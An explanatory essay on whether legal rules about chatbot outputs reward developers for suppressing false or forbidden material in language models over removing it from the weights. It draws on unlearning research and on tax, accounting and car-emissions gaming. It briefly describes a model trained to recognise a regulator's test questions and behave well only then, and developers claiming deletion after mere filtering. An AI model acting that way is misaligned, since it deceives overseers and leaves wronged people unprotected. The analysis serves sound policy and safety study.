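# Do legal incentives reward suppressing AI model behaviour over removing it?

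## What is the difference between suppressing a behaviour and removing it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which short piece is likely to come next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude around these models. Sometimes a model produces material that the law forbids or restricts, such as a long passage from a copyrighted novel, a private person's phone number, or a false statement about someone's past. The developer can respond by suppressing the material or removing it. Suppression makes the model, or the system around it, less likely to output the material, though the model may still contain it. Removal produces a model that does not contain it. Many legal rules apply to an AI system's outputs, so either response can satisfy them, and suppression is usually far cheaper. Whether the law therefore rewards suppression over removal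 depends partly on what each does inside the model.

A Norwegian case shows why the distinction matters. Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence (Fortune, 2025). According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the answer mixed the invention with true details, such as the name of his home town. The privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. ChatGPT later began to search the web when users asked about a person, and the murder story stopped appearing. But noyb's lawyer objected that AI companies cannot just "hide" false information from users while they still process it internally. However, noyb is a party to the dispute and could not see inside the model, and it wrote only that the false data "may" remain.

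It is unclear where the Holmen story came from, and it may never have appeared in any document, so an invented case is easier to follow. Suppose three web pages falsely state that a man named Tomas Verrin was convicted of fraud. A developer trains a chatbot on data that include those pages, and the chatbot repeats the claim to anyone who asks about him.

### How training puts knowledge into weights

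A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how it responds. A large model has billions of them. During training, a program takes a stretch of text, has the model assign a probability to every possible next piece, and compares the result with the piece that actually follows. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right piece, so it is close to zero if that probability was high and large if it was low. The program works out how the loss depends on each weight and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this process through a collection of text that may run to trillions of pieces.

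When the program reaches one of the three false pages, this procedure makes "fraud" slightly more probable after "Tomas Verrin was convicted of" by adjusting weights that countless other pages also adjust. No engineer enters a record about Verrin, and the file of weights doesn't contain one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a study of the company's own model Claude 3.5 Haiku, illustrates this with a question about the capital of the state where Dallas is. The study found one internal step that represented Dallas being in Texas and another that represented Austin being the capital of Texas. When the researchers swapped the Texas step for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which showed that the model had combined separate steps to produce "Austin" instead of looking it up.

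A company can delete a customer from a database by deleting the customer's row. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2025) that a model has no such row, so nobody can cleanly identify and delete a single training example from the weights. Researchers can still tell roughly, though not exactly, where a model stores knowledge. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) traced what models encode about 100 entities and located most of it in the MLP layers, one of the main types of component in a language model. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) points out that embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for individual words, also encode a good deal of factual information.

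*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it matters that developers don't know where a model stores a piece of data. The team trained two existing models, of 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on 1,200 profiles of fictional people, which included phone numbers and driver's licences. They split the profiles into six groups and let each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew where the data was stored. Leading methods for making a model forget did well when the team tested outputs, but were very poor at targeting the weights that held the data. When the team supplied the right location, even a simple method erased the data thoroughly. Developers of ordinary models don't have this information. They might plan for deletion before training begins. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research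 by the firm AE Studio on limiting access to knowledge that has both good and harmful uses, such as virology. But developers are unlikely to prepare in advance to delete one man's false record.

### Five ways to deal with the false record

A developer who receives a complaint from Verrin can intervene at several depths. The shallowest is an output filter, software around the model that blocks certain responses before users see them. For example, the developer might block any answer that contains Verrin's name close to the word "fraud". The weights don't change, and the model still generates the false sentence. Filters can also block too much. In an earlier complaint about a public figure's date of birth, noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) reported that OpenAI said it could block data on prompts with the man's name, but only by blocking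 all information about him. Cooper and colleagues point out that an operator may also have to keep the information it wants to filter, so the false record about Verrin may be stored in a second place.

A filter is also easy to lift. In its safeguards plan for models under its "ASL-3" safety standard, Anthropic describes classifiers that block dangerous uses in real time and says that some users get access to models without that restriction. A filter is also not part of the model's weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published for others to use and alter) gets whatever the weights encode, without the developer's filter.

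The system prompt, a text that the developer silently adds to every conversation, acts slightly closer to the model. It might include an instruction never to mention a conviction of Verrin's. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget, gives a notation for this. Write P_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to prompt x. Adding a text x₀ turns this into P_θ(y | x, x₀), which changes the prompt but leaves θ the same. Such instructions may not work, and they are generally imprecise. The web search that ended the Holmen story operates at about this depth, since it gives the model new text and does not by itself alter any weights.

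Refusal training does alter them. The developer trains the model further on questions about Verrin paired with answers such as "I don't know". This mainly changes the response, and the association between Verrin and fraud can survive underneath. The Anthropic study suggests how. The researchers found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, on by default, that makes the model reply that it lacks the information to answer. A separate set of features, active for familiar names, switches the circuit off. When the researchers artificially activated those features for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model stated that he plays chess. The study covers one model, and its method captures only a fraction of that model's computation. Still, it suggests that declining to answer is a separate mechanism, which training can strengthen without changing what the model would say if that mechanism failed.

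Machine unlearning, as most papers on language models use the term, aims to remove the association itself. Its most common form, gradient ascent, reverses training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on sentences the model should forget. This alone can quickly wreck the model's general ability, so developers add a second term that penalises damage on other text. They minimise L_forget + λL_retain, where λ sets the balance between the two terms. Other methods overwrite a fact with a substitute (such as that Verrin is an architect) or scramble the internal signals that a question about Verrin triggers.

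Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient-ascent methods in practice suppress material, though researchers often intend them to remove it. The reversed loss effectively trains the model to do worse whenever certain text appears in the prompt. One experiment in their survey compared a model's internal representations of questions it had supposedly forgotten, questions it was meant to retain and questions it had never seen. If the model had lost the forgotten material, it should have represented it like the never-seen material. Instead, the retained and never-seen questions stayed close together, while the supposedly forgotten ones formed a cluster far away. The model was still distinguishing them from the others, which fits with the finding that such content often returns under unusual prompts or after a little more training.

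Unlearning can also be narrow. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes superficial forgetting, which suppresses one phrasing of an answer, from deep forgetting, which covers every reasonable paraphrase. Which one a developer gets depends partly on the order of the model's earlier training. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) adds that a model can often rebuild a fact from related facts. If the weights no longer link Verrin to fraud but still link him to a prison and a release date, the fraud is still fairly easy to guess.

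The deepest intervention is data filtering with retraining. The developer removes the three pages from the training data and trains a new model from scratch, so the pages cannot have affected its weights. Researchers call this the "gold standard", but Boglioni and colleagues call it infeasible for current models because it is so expensive. Some cheaper methods give the same guarantee with less retraining, but they typically work only if the developer trained the original model in a special way.

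Someone then has to find the pages. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem for songs and books. A person who wants a song removed from a model rarely knows which documents, quotations and near-duplicates in a trillion-token collection support it, and the paper found that simple text searches often selected material too poor to produce more than weak suppression. A simple search for Verrin's name would miss a forum post that misspells it.

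### Why removal does not guarantee clean outputs

Cooper and colleagues sort these interventions by two aims. Targeted removal concerns the effect of training data on the weights; targeted suppression concerns what appears in outputs. Behind this lies a distinction between observed information, which the training data literally contain, and latent information, which a model can derive from patterns across the data. Removal can aim only at observed information, because it works by taking examples out before training. Suppression can reach latent information too, though it never guarantees that the model could not produce it. From here they derive five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods can deliver:

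1. Suppressing outputs does not replace removing training data. A statute that called for the removal of Verrin's data from a model would probably not accept a filter.
2. Removing training data does not guarantee that the outputs are clean.
3. A model is not equivalent to its outputs. Researchers mostly judge unlearning by prompting the model and reading the answers, and, as Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, also argue, such tests cannot verify whether information is gone or merely suppressed.
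4. A model is not equivalent to the uses that people make of its outputs. A harmless answer about where Verrin works can help someone who wants to harass him.
5. Unlearning has unintended consequences. A filter on Verrin's name also blocks accurate answers about his business.

Removing data from a model's training set can still leave the model able to produce the unwanted output. Cooper and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. The training data contain no unlicensed, in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they do contain people's own photographs in which the character appears, for instance from Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model produced an image that a court could find substantially similar to the original. It did so even though it is a gold-standard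 model with respect to Disney's own drawings, having never been trained on them. One image doesn't show how often this happens, but it is enough to show that removal gives no guarantee. The developers could also remove the photographs, but they would then have to decide whether to remove pictures of costumes and other cartoon mice.

Something similar could happen to Verrin. Suppose the developer finds all three pages and retrains the model without them, but the new training data still mention him once, in the results of a local running race. The Anthropic study found that Claude can invent details about a person when the name is familiar enough to switch off its default refusal but it has no other information about them. No one knows whether the retrained model would invent a crime.

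Holmen is in a worse position because, if ChatGPT invented the murder story, there may be no page to remove from the training data. noyb wrote that he could not be absolutely sure the story had been erased unless OpenAI retrained the entire model. If Cooper and colleagues are right, even retraining would not make him sure, and he probably needs some form of suppression.

### A quarrel over the word "unlearning"

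Much of the confusion between the two aims comes from vocabulary. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" and should reserve it for making a model match, exactly or approximately, one retrained without the deleted data. Let D be the training data and F the "forget set", the part that the developer must delete. Let Θ′ be the altered model and Θ_R a model trained from scratch on D without F. Exact unlearning means that Θ′ and Θ_R follow the same probability distribution. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so no two runs give quite the same weights. Approximate unlearning means that the distance between the two distributions is at most some tolerance τ. Researchers may choose among several measures of distance, but the comparison is always with the retrained model.

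This definition excludes filters, refusal training and the editing of single facts. Yoon and colleagues object only to calling these techniques unlearning, not to the techniques themselves. The term is now used much more broadly. *Nullify* (2026), for example, presents an unlearning method that updates no weights as a way to support the right to erasure in European data protection law.

The loose usage also distorts testing. Many benchmarks count a model as successful when it fails to give the reference answer. A model that refuses everything then scores perfectly, while a properly retrained model looks worse because it might get part of an answer right from other sources. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission. If the developer later blocks the model from reproducing those solutions, the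 model passes the usual test but may still be better at mathematics than it would have been without them.

They consider the objection that it is enough for the model not to answer. They agree that non-disclosure is valuable and often sufficient where the main risk is exposure, as it is in many deployments. But they think it falls short when the purpose is to undo the influence of the data, or when the forgetting has to survive later changes to the model. There is less disagreement here than the title suggests. Ren and colleagues also think that suppression may be enough for many commercial products, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that interested parties care mostly about outputs.

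A filter that worked reliably would remedy most of the harm to Verrin, who complains that strangers read a lie about him, but it wouldn't help him if the developer published the weights. The strict definition also has a gap, because it assumes there is a forget set, F. If no document contained the story about Holmen, F is empty and there is nothing to unlearn.

### Recoverability

Suppression can be more or less thorough. Recoverability measures how much of a suppressed ability returns for a stated amount of effort, which is more useful than a yes-or-no answer about whether the information is "still there". In an invented example, a model gives the false record in reply to 80 out of 100 questions about Verrin before any treatment, and to 2 after unlearning. The developer then applies 50 steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples, here biographies of other people), and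 the number rises to 60. A model that never saw the three pages reaches only 3 after the same 50 steps. The gap between 60 and 3 is evidence that the first model's weights had kept most of the record.

The 60 would be hard to interpret without that comparison. Ren and colleagues report that one kind of attack, which tunes a model's numerical input directly instead of writing words, is powerful enough to extract statements the model has never seen, so its success doesn't show what the weights contained. Yoon and colleagues therefore want recovery tests to use a retrained model as the reference. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses the same comparison, in which harmless fine-tuning should not bring the target back in a retrained model but tends to do so in an unlearned one.

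The effort has to be stated because people differ in what they can do to a model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels of unlearning. Behavioural suppression holds against people who can only type ordinary prompts. Attenuation weakens the information inside the model but doesn't eliminate it. True forgetting, where the model behaves like one trained without the data, would hold even against someone with full access to the weights. It remains an open challenge for large models.

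A recent experiment suggests that methods can't be ranked simply by how deeply they remove knowledge. *DETER* (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge in models of up to 1 billion weights. The researchers filtered medical documents out of the training data and, at intervals during training, applied updates that suppressed medical knowledge. These models were substantially harder to teach medicine by fine-tuning than models trained with filtering alone. A model that lacks some knowledge may therefore still learn it easily, so a developer worried about what others will do with published weights may want to use suppression as well as removal.

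### Three kinds of legal rule

Compliance with an output-level rule depends on what the system produces for users. An invented example is "The provider of a chatbot must ensure that it does not attribute to an identifiable person a criminal conviction which that person does not have." A working filter on Verrin's name satisfies this rule, whatever the weights encode. Retraining without the three pages might not, because the new model could invent a conviction.

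Compliance with a model-level rule depends on what the weights contain or what someone can recover from them. An example is "No one may publish a model which, after 500 steps of fine-tuning, states a deleted record more often than a model trained without it." The filter would not help a developer comply with this rule. Retraining would satisfy it almost by definition, if the developer found all the pages, and unlearning would satisfy it only if the measured recoverability were low enough.

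Under a process rule, compliance depends on which steps the developer took and documented: "Within 60 days of a justified complaint, the provider must search its training data for the false statement, exclude every match from the next training run and keep a record of the search." A provider can comply fully, miss the forum post with the misspelt name, and still release a chatbot that calls Verrin a fraudster. Cooper and colleagues lean towards such rules. They expect that perfect results will remain unattainable and that judges and regulators will have to assess whether a developer made reasonable best efforts. They leave policymakers to decide whether a filter is a reasonable effort or whether retraining is required.

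## Why would a rule about outputs reward hiding a problem instead of fixing it?

If a rule depends only on a chatbot's outputs, a developer can comply either by filtering out the false record about Verrin or by retraining the model without it, and filtering costs far less. Taxpayers, company directors and carmakers faced similar choices long before language models existed. Researchers who studied them developed a fairly general account of when people pass a legal test without doing what lawmakers hoped.

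### Obeying the words and defeating the policy

In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, the legal scholar Doreen McBarnet (2001) distinguished four responses to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly (committed compliance), some complain but pay (capitulative compliance), and some invent expenses or carry cash abroad in a suitcase (non-compliance). People with good lawyers can also use creative compliance, rearranging their affairs so that the tax, as written, no longer applies to them. They can then say that what they did was perfectly legal, although the tax has not achieved its purpose. McBarnet based this on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, including joint research with Christopher Whelan on company accounts.

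Creative compliers look for gaps, exemptions and precise rules in a law. A gap lets them ask where the law says they can't do something. When the British government proposed value added tax on domestic fuel, some institutions, including student residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but kept them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax as a business, and sold the institution hot water, which was not taxed. If there is an exemption, creative compliers restructure what they do to fit inside it. A precise rule shows them exactly where the boundary is. British employers owed national insurance contributions on salaries but not on shares, so financial firms paid large bonuses in shares. Lawmakers extended the charge to payments in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Firms then switched to fine wine, which employees could sell at once but which was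 not traded on a recognised exchange.

An AI rule could easily offer all three. A hypothetical rule might read, "A chatbot must not attribute a false conviction to a person in more than 2 of the regulator's 100 standard questions, unless correction is technically infeasible." A developer could tune its filter to the 100 questions. It could build a system in which correction really is infeasible, then claim the exemption. It could also publish the weights, since the rule does not cover them.

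McBarnet's main example is the "orphan subsidiary", a device that many well-known British companies used in the 1980s. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' profits and debts in its accounts, so that investors could see the whole group. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. Suppose that A wanted to borrow heavily for a risky takeover without showing the debt:

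1. A set up B and divided B's capital equally between ordinary shares and preference shares.
2. A took the ordinary shares and A's bank took the preference shares. A now owned exactly half of B, which is not more than half.
3. A and the bank each appointed half of the directors, so A did not control the composition of the board.
4. The directors appointed by A had two votes for every one that the bank's directors had, so A could win any vote.
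5. B borrowed the money. B was not legally a subsidiary, so the debt stayed out of A's group accounts.

The accounts now made the company look healthier than it was, which could raise its share price, its managers' performance pay and its capacity to borrow. The law was meant to reveal what A controlled. It tested for two common signs of control, and A removed those signs while keeping control. A filter on Verrin's name can work the same way. The usual sign that a model contains a false record is that it repeats the record to users, and the filter can stop this while leaving the record in the model.

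A successful prosecution had made the device easier to defend. In 1981 prosecutors won a case against directors whose group accounts included a company they said they effectively controlled but had not yet fully acquired. The Department of Trade then stressed that companies must follow the definitions strictly. Companies with orphan subsidiaries later cited the case to argue that the law required them to leave those subsidiaries out of their group accounts. Lawmakers eventually replaced the two tests with broader principles, which also had problems.

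McBarnet thought that creative compliance requires a particular attitude as well as badly drafted law: people must treat the law as material to work on rather than a policy to carry out. We can therefore learn from a rule's wording how a developer could avoid its purpose without breaking it, but a developer that shares the rule's aims may not take the opportunity.

### Compliance on paper

Process rules have a related weakness. Much American law reduces or eliminates a company's liability for misconduct if the company had an "effective" internal compliance programme, such as a code of conduct with training and monitoring. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Kimberly Krawiec argued that there was little evidence these programmes reduced misconduct. A court can easily check that a programme exists, but it is hard to tell whether it works, particularly after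 something has gone wrong. A firm that profits from prohibited conduct can therefore copy the outward features of a good programme and carry on, which Krawiec called cosmetic compliance. She accepted that most managers are probably sincere, but noted that their firms still have to buy the same expensive structures to avoid harsh treatment when an employee eventually breaks the law.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described something similar, usually called symbolic compliance, in her research on American employment discrimination law. Employers responded to vague duties by creating equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which showed that they took the law seriously. Over time, courts came to treat such structures as evidence of compliance. This can happen without anyone being cynical, because the people who run the offices and the judges may all believe in them.

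The invented rule described earlier gives a provider 60 days to search its training data for a false statement, exclude every match and keep a record. The provider could run one search for the exact words "Tomas Verrin", find one of the three pages, exclude it, and file a flawless report. The regulator would get the same report whether the provider was being cynical or its compliance department didn't know how poorly exact searches perform.

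### Effort goes where someone is measuring

Developers may also neglect removal without looking for a loophole. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard argument in 1991. An employee has two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. A teacher, for example, can raise test scores and encourage curiosity. If the school pays a bonus for scores, the teacher will spend more time on the test, which leaves less time for curiosity if both tasks draw on the same limited hours. A bigger bonus makes this worse. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may sometimes do better to pay a fixed salary than to reward the measurable task strongly.

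An AI developer has only so many engineers and so much computing power. If a regulator fines it for bad outputs but never examines its weights, the developer will reasonably put its best people on filters and refusal training. If the fines double, it may move people from removal research to filters. This depends on the two kinds of work competing for resources. Sometimes they overlap, as when a team that searches the training data for a false record also learns which outputs to block. In those cases, higher fines for bad outputs could also lead to some extra removal.

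### A small cost model

A simple calculation shows how large the incentive might be. Suppose that a developer must choose between suppressing a false record and removing it. Let C_S and C_R be the costs of suppression and removal, q_S and q_R the chances that the developer later fails the legal test, and P the penalty for failing. The expected total cost of suppression is C_S + q_S·P, and the expected total cost of removal is C_R + q_R·P. Removal is cheaper overall only if

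P × (q_S − q_R) > C_R − C_S.

In words, the penalty multiplied by the fall in the chance of failing must exceed the extra cost of removal.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppression costs 1 unit, removal costs 10, and the penalty is 100. In one version of the law, the regulator types ordinary questions into the chatbot. In the other, the regulator first fine-tunes a copy of the model for a fixed number of steps and then asks the questions.

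| Regulator's test | Total cost of suppression | Total cost of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 1 + 2% of 100 = 3 | 10 + 1% of 100 = 11 |
| Prompting after fine-tuning | 1 + 60% of 100 = 61 | 10 + 5% of 100 = 15 |

When the test uses ordinary prompting, suppression is much cheaper than removal. Removal costs 9 units more and reduces the chance of failing by only one percentage point, so the penalty would have to exceed 900 units before removal became the cheaper choice. When the test includes fine-tuning, the break-even penalty is only about 16 units. With these numbers, a lawmaker who wanted removal would achieve more by adding fine-tuning to the test than by multiplying the fine by eight.

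The regulator could test a random sample of cases with fine-tuning, the harder test, and use ordinary prompting for the rest. Removal would become cheaper than suppression once fine-tuning was used in more than about 15% of cases, provided developers couldn't predict which ones.

The result also depends on the cost of removal. A developer that is about to train a new model anyway only has to pay to find the three web pages and leave them out, not for a whole training run. If that cost 1.5 units, removal would cost 2.5 in total and suppression 3, so removal would be cheaper even under ordinary prompting. The developer would probably still need a filter until the new model was ready.

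Removal does not guarantee clean outputs, as the Mickey Mouse image showed. Suppose that a filtered chatbot makes a false claim about Verrin in 1% of tests, while a retrained one, which retains his name but little information about him, falsely accuses him of a crime in 2%. Then q_S − q_R is negative. No penalty under this test, however large, makes removal worthwhile, and a lawmaker who responded to bad outputs by raising the fine would give developers more reason to suppress.

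The model makes the simplifying assumption that the developer can estimate its chances of failing and cares only about legal costs, not reputation or conscience. It also treats the choice as all or nothing, when a developer can do some of each. Krawiec gave the same two conditions as the model, arguing that a firm might profit from breaking the law and keeping a cosmetic compliance programme if the penalty is too low or detection is imperfect.

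### What carmakers did

European carmakers provide a good test of the theory because researchers could compare the regulator's measurements with emissions on the road. In 2007 the European Union announced a limit of 130 grams per kilometre on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars, aiming to cut emissions by 18%. The limit became law in 2009, took effect in stages from 2012 and was fully binding in 2015. Reynaert (2020) calculated in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* that a carmaker that stayed at the 2007 average of 146 grams would have owed a penalty of €1,280 per car, when the average car sold for €22,250.

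A carmaker could comply by changing its prices to sell more of its cleaner models, designing smaller cars, improving its engines, or improving the test result without improving the car. The official figure came from a laboratory, where a driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds on a kind of treadmill. Carmakers funded the test facilities. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes techniques such as taping over the test car's seams, removing its side mirrors and over-inflating its tyres. European rules did not expressly forbid firms from submitting modified cars, so this is close to a pure case of McBarnet's gap.

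To find out how much fuel the cars used on real roads, Reynaert and Sallee obtained records from a Dutch fuel-card company. Drivers swiped a card at the pump and entered their odometer reading, so the researchers could divide the litres bought by the distance driven since the last visit. After discarding unreliable entries, they had 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers, in more than 2,500 types of car. They calculated the performance gap as (r − l)/l, where r is fuel consumption on the road and l is the official laboratory figure.

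The gap between official and on-road fuel consumption rose from about 12% for the oldest models in the data to almost 55% for models released in 2014. Between the 2006 and 2014 models, official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres to less than 4. On-road consumption only fell from 6.5 litres to 5.9 after 2008. Reynaert and Sallee estimated that about 65% of the measured gains since the policy began were false. The gap grew substantially at all ten brands with the most data, including European, American and Japanese firms.

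The evidence that the gap grew is strong, but the evidence for why it grew is weaker. Most of the drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could affect the size of the gap in any year, but it would explain the growth only if their driving had become steadily less economical compared with other people's. The gap still grew after controlling for the model of car, the season, the distance driven and the age of the car, although controlling for age reduced the estimated rise by 2014 from about 41 percentage points to 34. But the limit applied to the whole industry, so there was no comparison group, and several countries introduced their own emissions taxes in the same years. Reynaert and Sallee called the evidence suggestive, but they could not think of a plausible alternative explanation. They counted every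 improvement that didn't reach the road as gaming. Some of those improvements could have been honest engineering that happened to suit the laboratory test, so the 65% doesn't measure how much of the gap was intentional.

Reynaert then studied how this affected the policy, using sales data from seven countries. Average official emissions there fell by 14% between 2007 and 2011, from 147 to 126 grams, but cars did not become smaller or less powerful. The official figures were improving about twice as fast as before the announcement. Comparing them with the road data, he attributed 70% of the extra improvement to gaming and 30% to better technology. He had collected the road data with Sallee, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other. In his simulation of the car market, the limit reduced real emissions by about 5%, compared with 12.6% under full enforcement and no gaming. Both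 figures come on top of a 6% improvement that he assumed would have happened without any limit, which is why even full enforcement seems to fall short of 18%.

Carmakers both improved their cars and gamed the official rating, whereas the small cost model would have predicted that they would choose only the cheapest route. Reynaert and Sallee's model explains why they did both. Let x be a car's true fuel consumption and g the amount by which the official rating understates it. The rule requires the rating, x − g, not to exceed some level σ. Let λ be the amount per car that the firm would save if the regulator loosened the limit by one unit, and let D be the number of cars it sells. If buyers see through the gaming, the firm games until the cost of one more unit, h′(g), equals λD, and improves the real car until the production cost of one more unit, −c′(x), equals β + λ, where β is the value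 of the fuel saving to the buyer. The first steps on each route are cheap and later ones are more expensive, so the firm does some of both. Other things equal, a stricter limit raises λ, which increases both real improvement and gaming.

The cost h(g) includes the risk of punishment. Reynaert inferred from carmakers' choice to game that they expected lawsuits and bad publicity to cost less than the alternatives. Reynaert and Sallee suspected that firms felt protected because their competitors were gaming too, and a regulator can hardly take most new cars off the market at once. Competition also added pressure to game. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, emissions rules roughly tripled what a single firm gained by gaming when all the others were honest.

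Car buyers had little reason to object to the gaming. It misled them about fuel costs, but it also saved carmakers the expense of complying, and carmakers passed part of that saving on through lower prices. Reynaert and Sallee found that, under a wide range of assumptions, buyers benefited overall even if they fully believed the ratings. The harm fell on the public, through air pollution and climate change. AI developers may be in a similar position, since the people who pay for a chatbot are mostly not the people it makes false claims about. Verrin, who has no subscription, can complain but can't threaten to cancel.

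The design of the emissions limit mattered as well as its enforcement. Germany, whose carmakers sell heavier cars, had secured a rule that gave heavier cars a looser target. This made selling more small cars a much less attractive way to comply, which pushed firms towards improving their technology or gaming the test. In Reynaert's simulation, a flat limit for all cars reduced real emissions by nearly 12%, even though carmakers could still game the test. So a rule can encourage gaming by making an honest way to comply less attractive, even if nobody intended that.

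### Fraud is something else

The best-known emissions scandal was a crime rather than creative compliance. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006. They realised that they couldn't meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides and also attract enough customers, so they wrote software that recognised the published test cycle. The car ran its emission controls properly during a test but reduced them on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

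Regulators call such software a "defeat device", and American law prohibits it. Volkswagen employees hid it from regulators. When a university's road tests revealed the discrepancy in 2014, they spent more than 18 months blaming innocent technical faults. One update made the software better at detecting tests, but they said it improved the car's durability and emissions. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies, including conspiracy to defraud the United States and obstruction of justice.

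Volkswagen's case differs from the orphan subsidiary mainly because Volkswagen had no argument it could safely make in public. A creative complier has a legal opinion it can produce on request. McBarnet once described this as "fraud insurance", because if a court rejects a tax scheme, the participants may owe the tax but are not branded as criminals. An AI developer crosses the same line as Volkswagen if it tells a regulator that it has deleted a record when it has only filtered it. The closest thing to a defeat device would be a model trained to recognise the regulator's test questions and to behave well only when it gets them. A developer that openly says it uses a filter is not deceiving the regulator in either of these ways.

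Volkswagen's choice looks foolish in hindsight. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, it had paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation over some 11 million vehicles by July 2026. That is roughly €2,900 per vehicle. In the cost model, P was enormous, and the people who made the decision presumably thought q was tiny. They had some reason to worry, because seven makers of truck engines had settled very similar charges for more than a billion dollars in 1998, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. But the official test stayed predictable, which made it easy to beat. A week after formally accusing Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would start screening for defeat devices, as its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records. Volkswagen's own settlement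 also required it to test its cars in use with portable equipment of the kind that had exposed it. Such testing changes q directly, much as the fine-tuning test does in the invented example.

Many practices that fall between taping seams and installing secret software are disputed. European law prohibits devices that weaken a car's emission controls in normal use, but exempts those needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and for safe operation. The EU Court of Justice's *GSMB Invest* (2022) concerned an Austrian company that had bought a Volkswagen van. The company said that after a software update in 2017, the van cleaned its exhaust fully only between 15 and 33°C and at altitudes below 1,000 metres. The Austrian court that referred the case pointed out that the temperature in Germany and Austria is below 15°C more often than not. The dealer replied that the real threshold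 was nearer 10°C, that every maker of that generation of diesel used such a "temperature window", and that the German approval authority had accepted it.

This is the exemption, McBarnet's second material, and it gave the firm a legal argument it could defend openly. The EU's top court had already partly weakened that argument in December 2020, when it ruled that a device which merely slows the ageing or clogging of an engine does not qualify, as reported in Bloomberg's *Volkswagen Loses EU Top Court Ruling in Diesel Scandal* (2020). The device has to protect against sudden and exceptional damage that makes the car dangerous to drive. But in July 2026 the High Court in London rejected most of the claims that other carmakers (Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan) had used illegal devices, though it did find some breaches. The trial examined 20 sample cars in litigation by about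 1.6 million people, and Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) described it as only the first stage. McBarnet wrote that nobody can say whether a creative scheme is legal until it has won or lost in court, which for diesel cars has so far taken more than ten years.

### When is suppression creative compliance?

An ordinary output filter is more like a catalytic converter than a defeat device. Volkswagen's software cleaned the exhaust in the laboratory and let the pollution out on the road, whereas an ordinary filter on Verrin's name works for every user of the developer's chatbot, whether or not a regulator is watching. In a car with a catalytic converter, the engine still produces harmful gases, but the converter treats them before they reach the air. European emissions law covers both techniques that reduce pollutants as they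 form and techniques that clean them up afterwards, and drivers don't feel cheated when they learn that their car has a catalyst.

Emissions law exists to protect the air outside the car, and gases that never leave the car harm nobody. Likewise, if an AI rule is meant only to stop strangers from reading lies about people, a reliable filter fulfils that purpose. A developer who uses one is complying, perhaps in the fully committed sense. Suppression becomes creative compliance only if the rule has a purpose beyond controlling outputs.

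The same filter under the same wording can therefore fall into either category, depending on why legislators passed the rule. If they passed the earlier invented rule against attributing false convictions to people because people had lost jobs after employers looked them up, the filter does what they wanted. But if they thought companies should not hold false criminal records about anyone, and wrote about outputs because outputs were easy to check, the filter complies with the wording and leaves in place what they objected to, just as the orphan subsidiary did. Krawiec attached a similar condition to her own argument, which assumes that a rule has a substantive purpose. If Congress had required codes of ethics merely to calm irrational investors, a cosmetic code might have been all it needed.

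A rule about outputs can also apply beyond the developer's own chatbot without being concerned with the weights for their own sake. If lawmakers want to keep instructions for making a virus away from the public, they don't much care what the weights contain while they stay on a company's server, but they do care if the company publishes them, because people who download the weights don't get the filter. A filter that works on the company's website but is missing from every downloaded copy is rather like a car's emission control that stops working below 15°C. As with the phrase "normal use" for cars, whether that is acceptable depends on how people can be expected to use the product.

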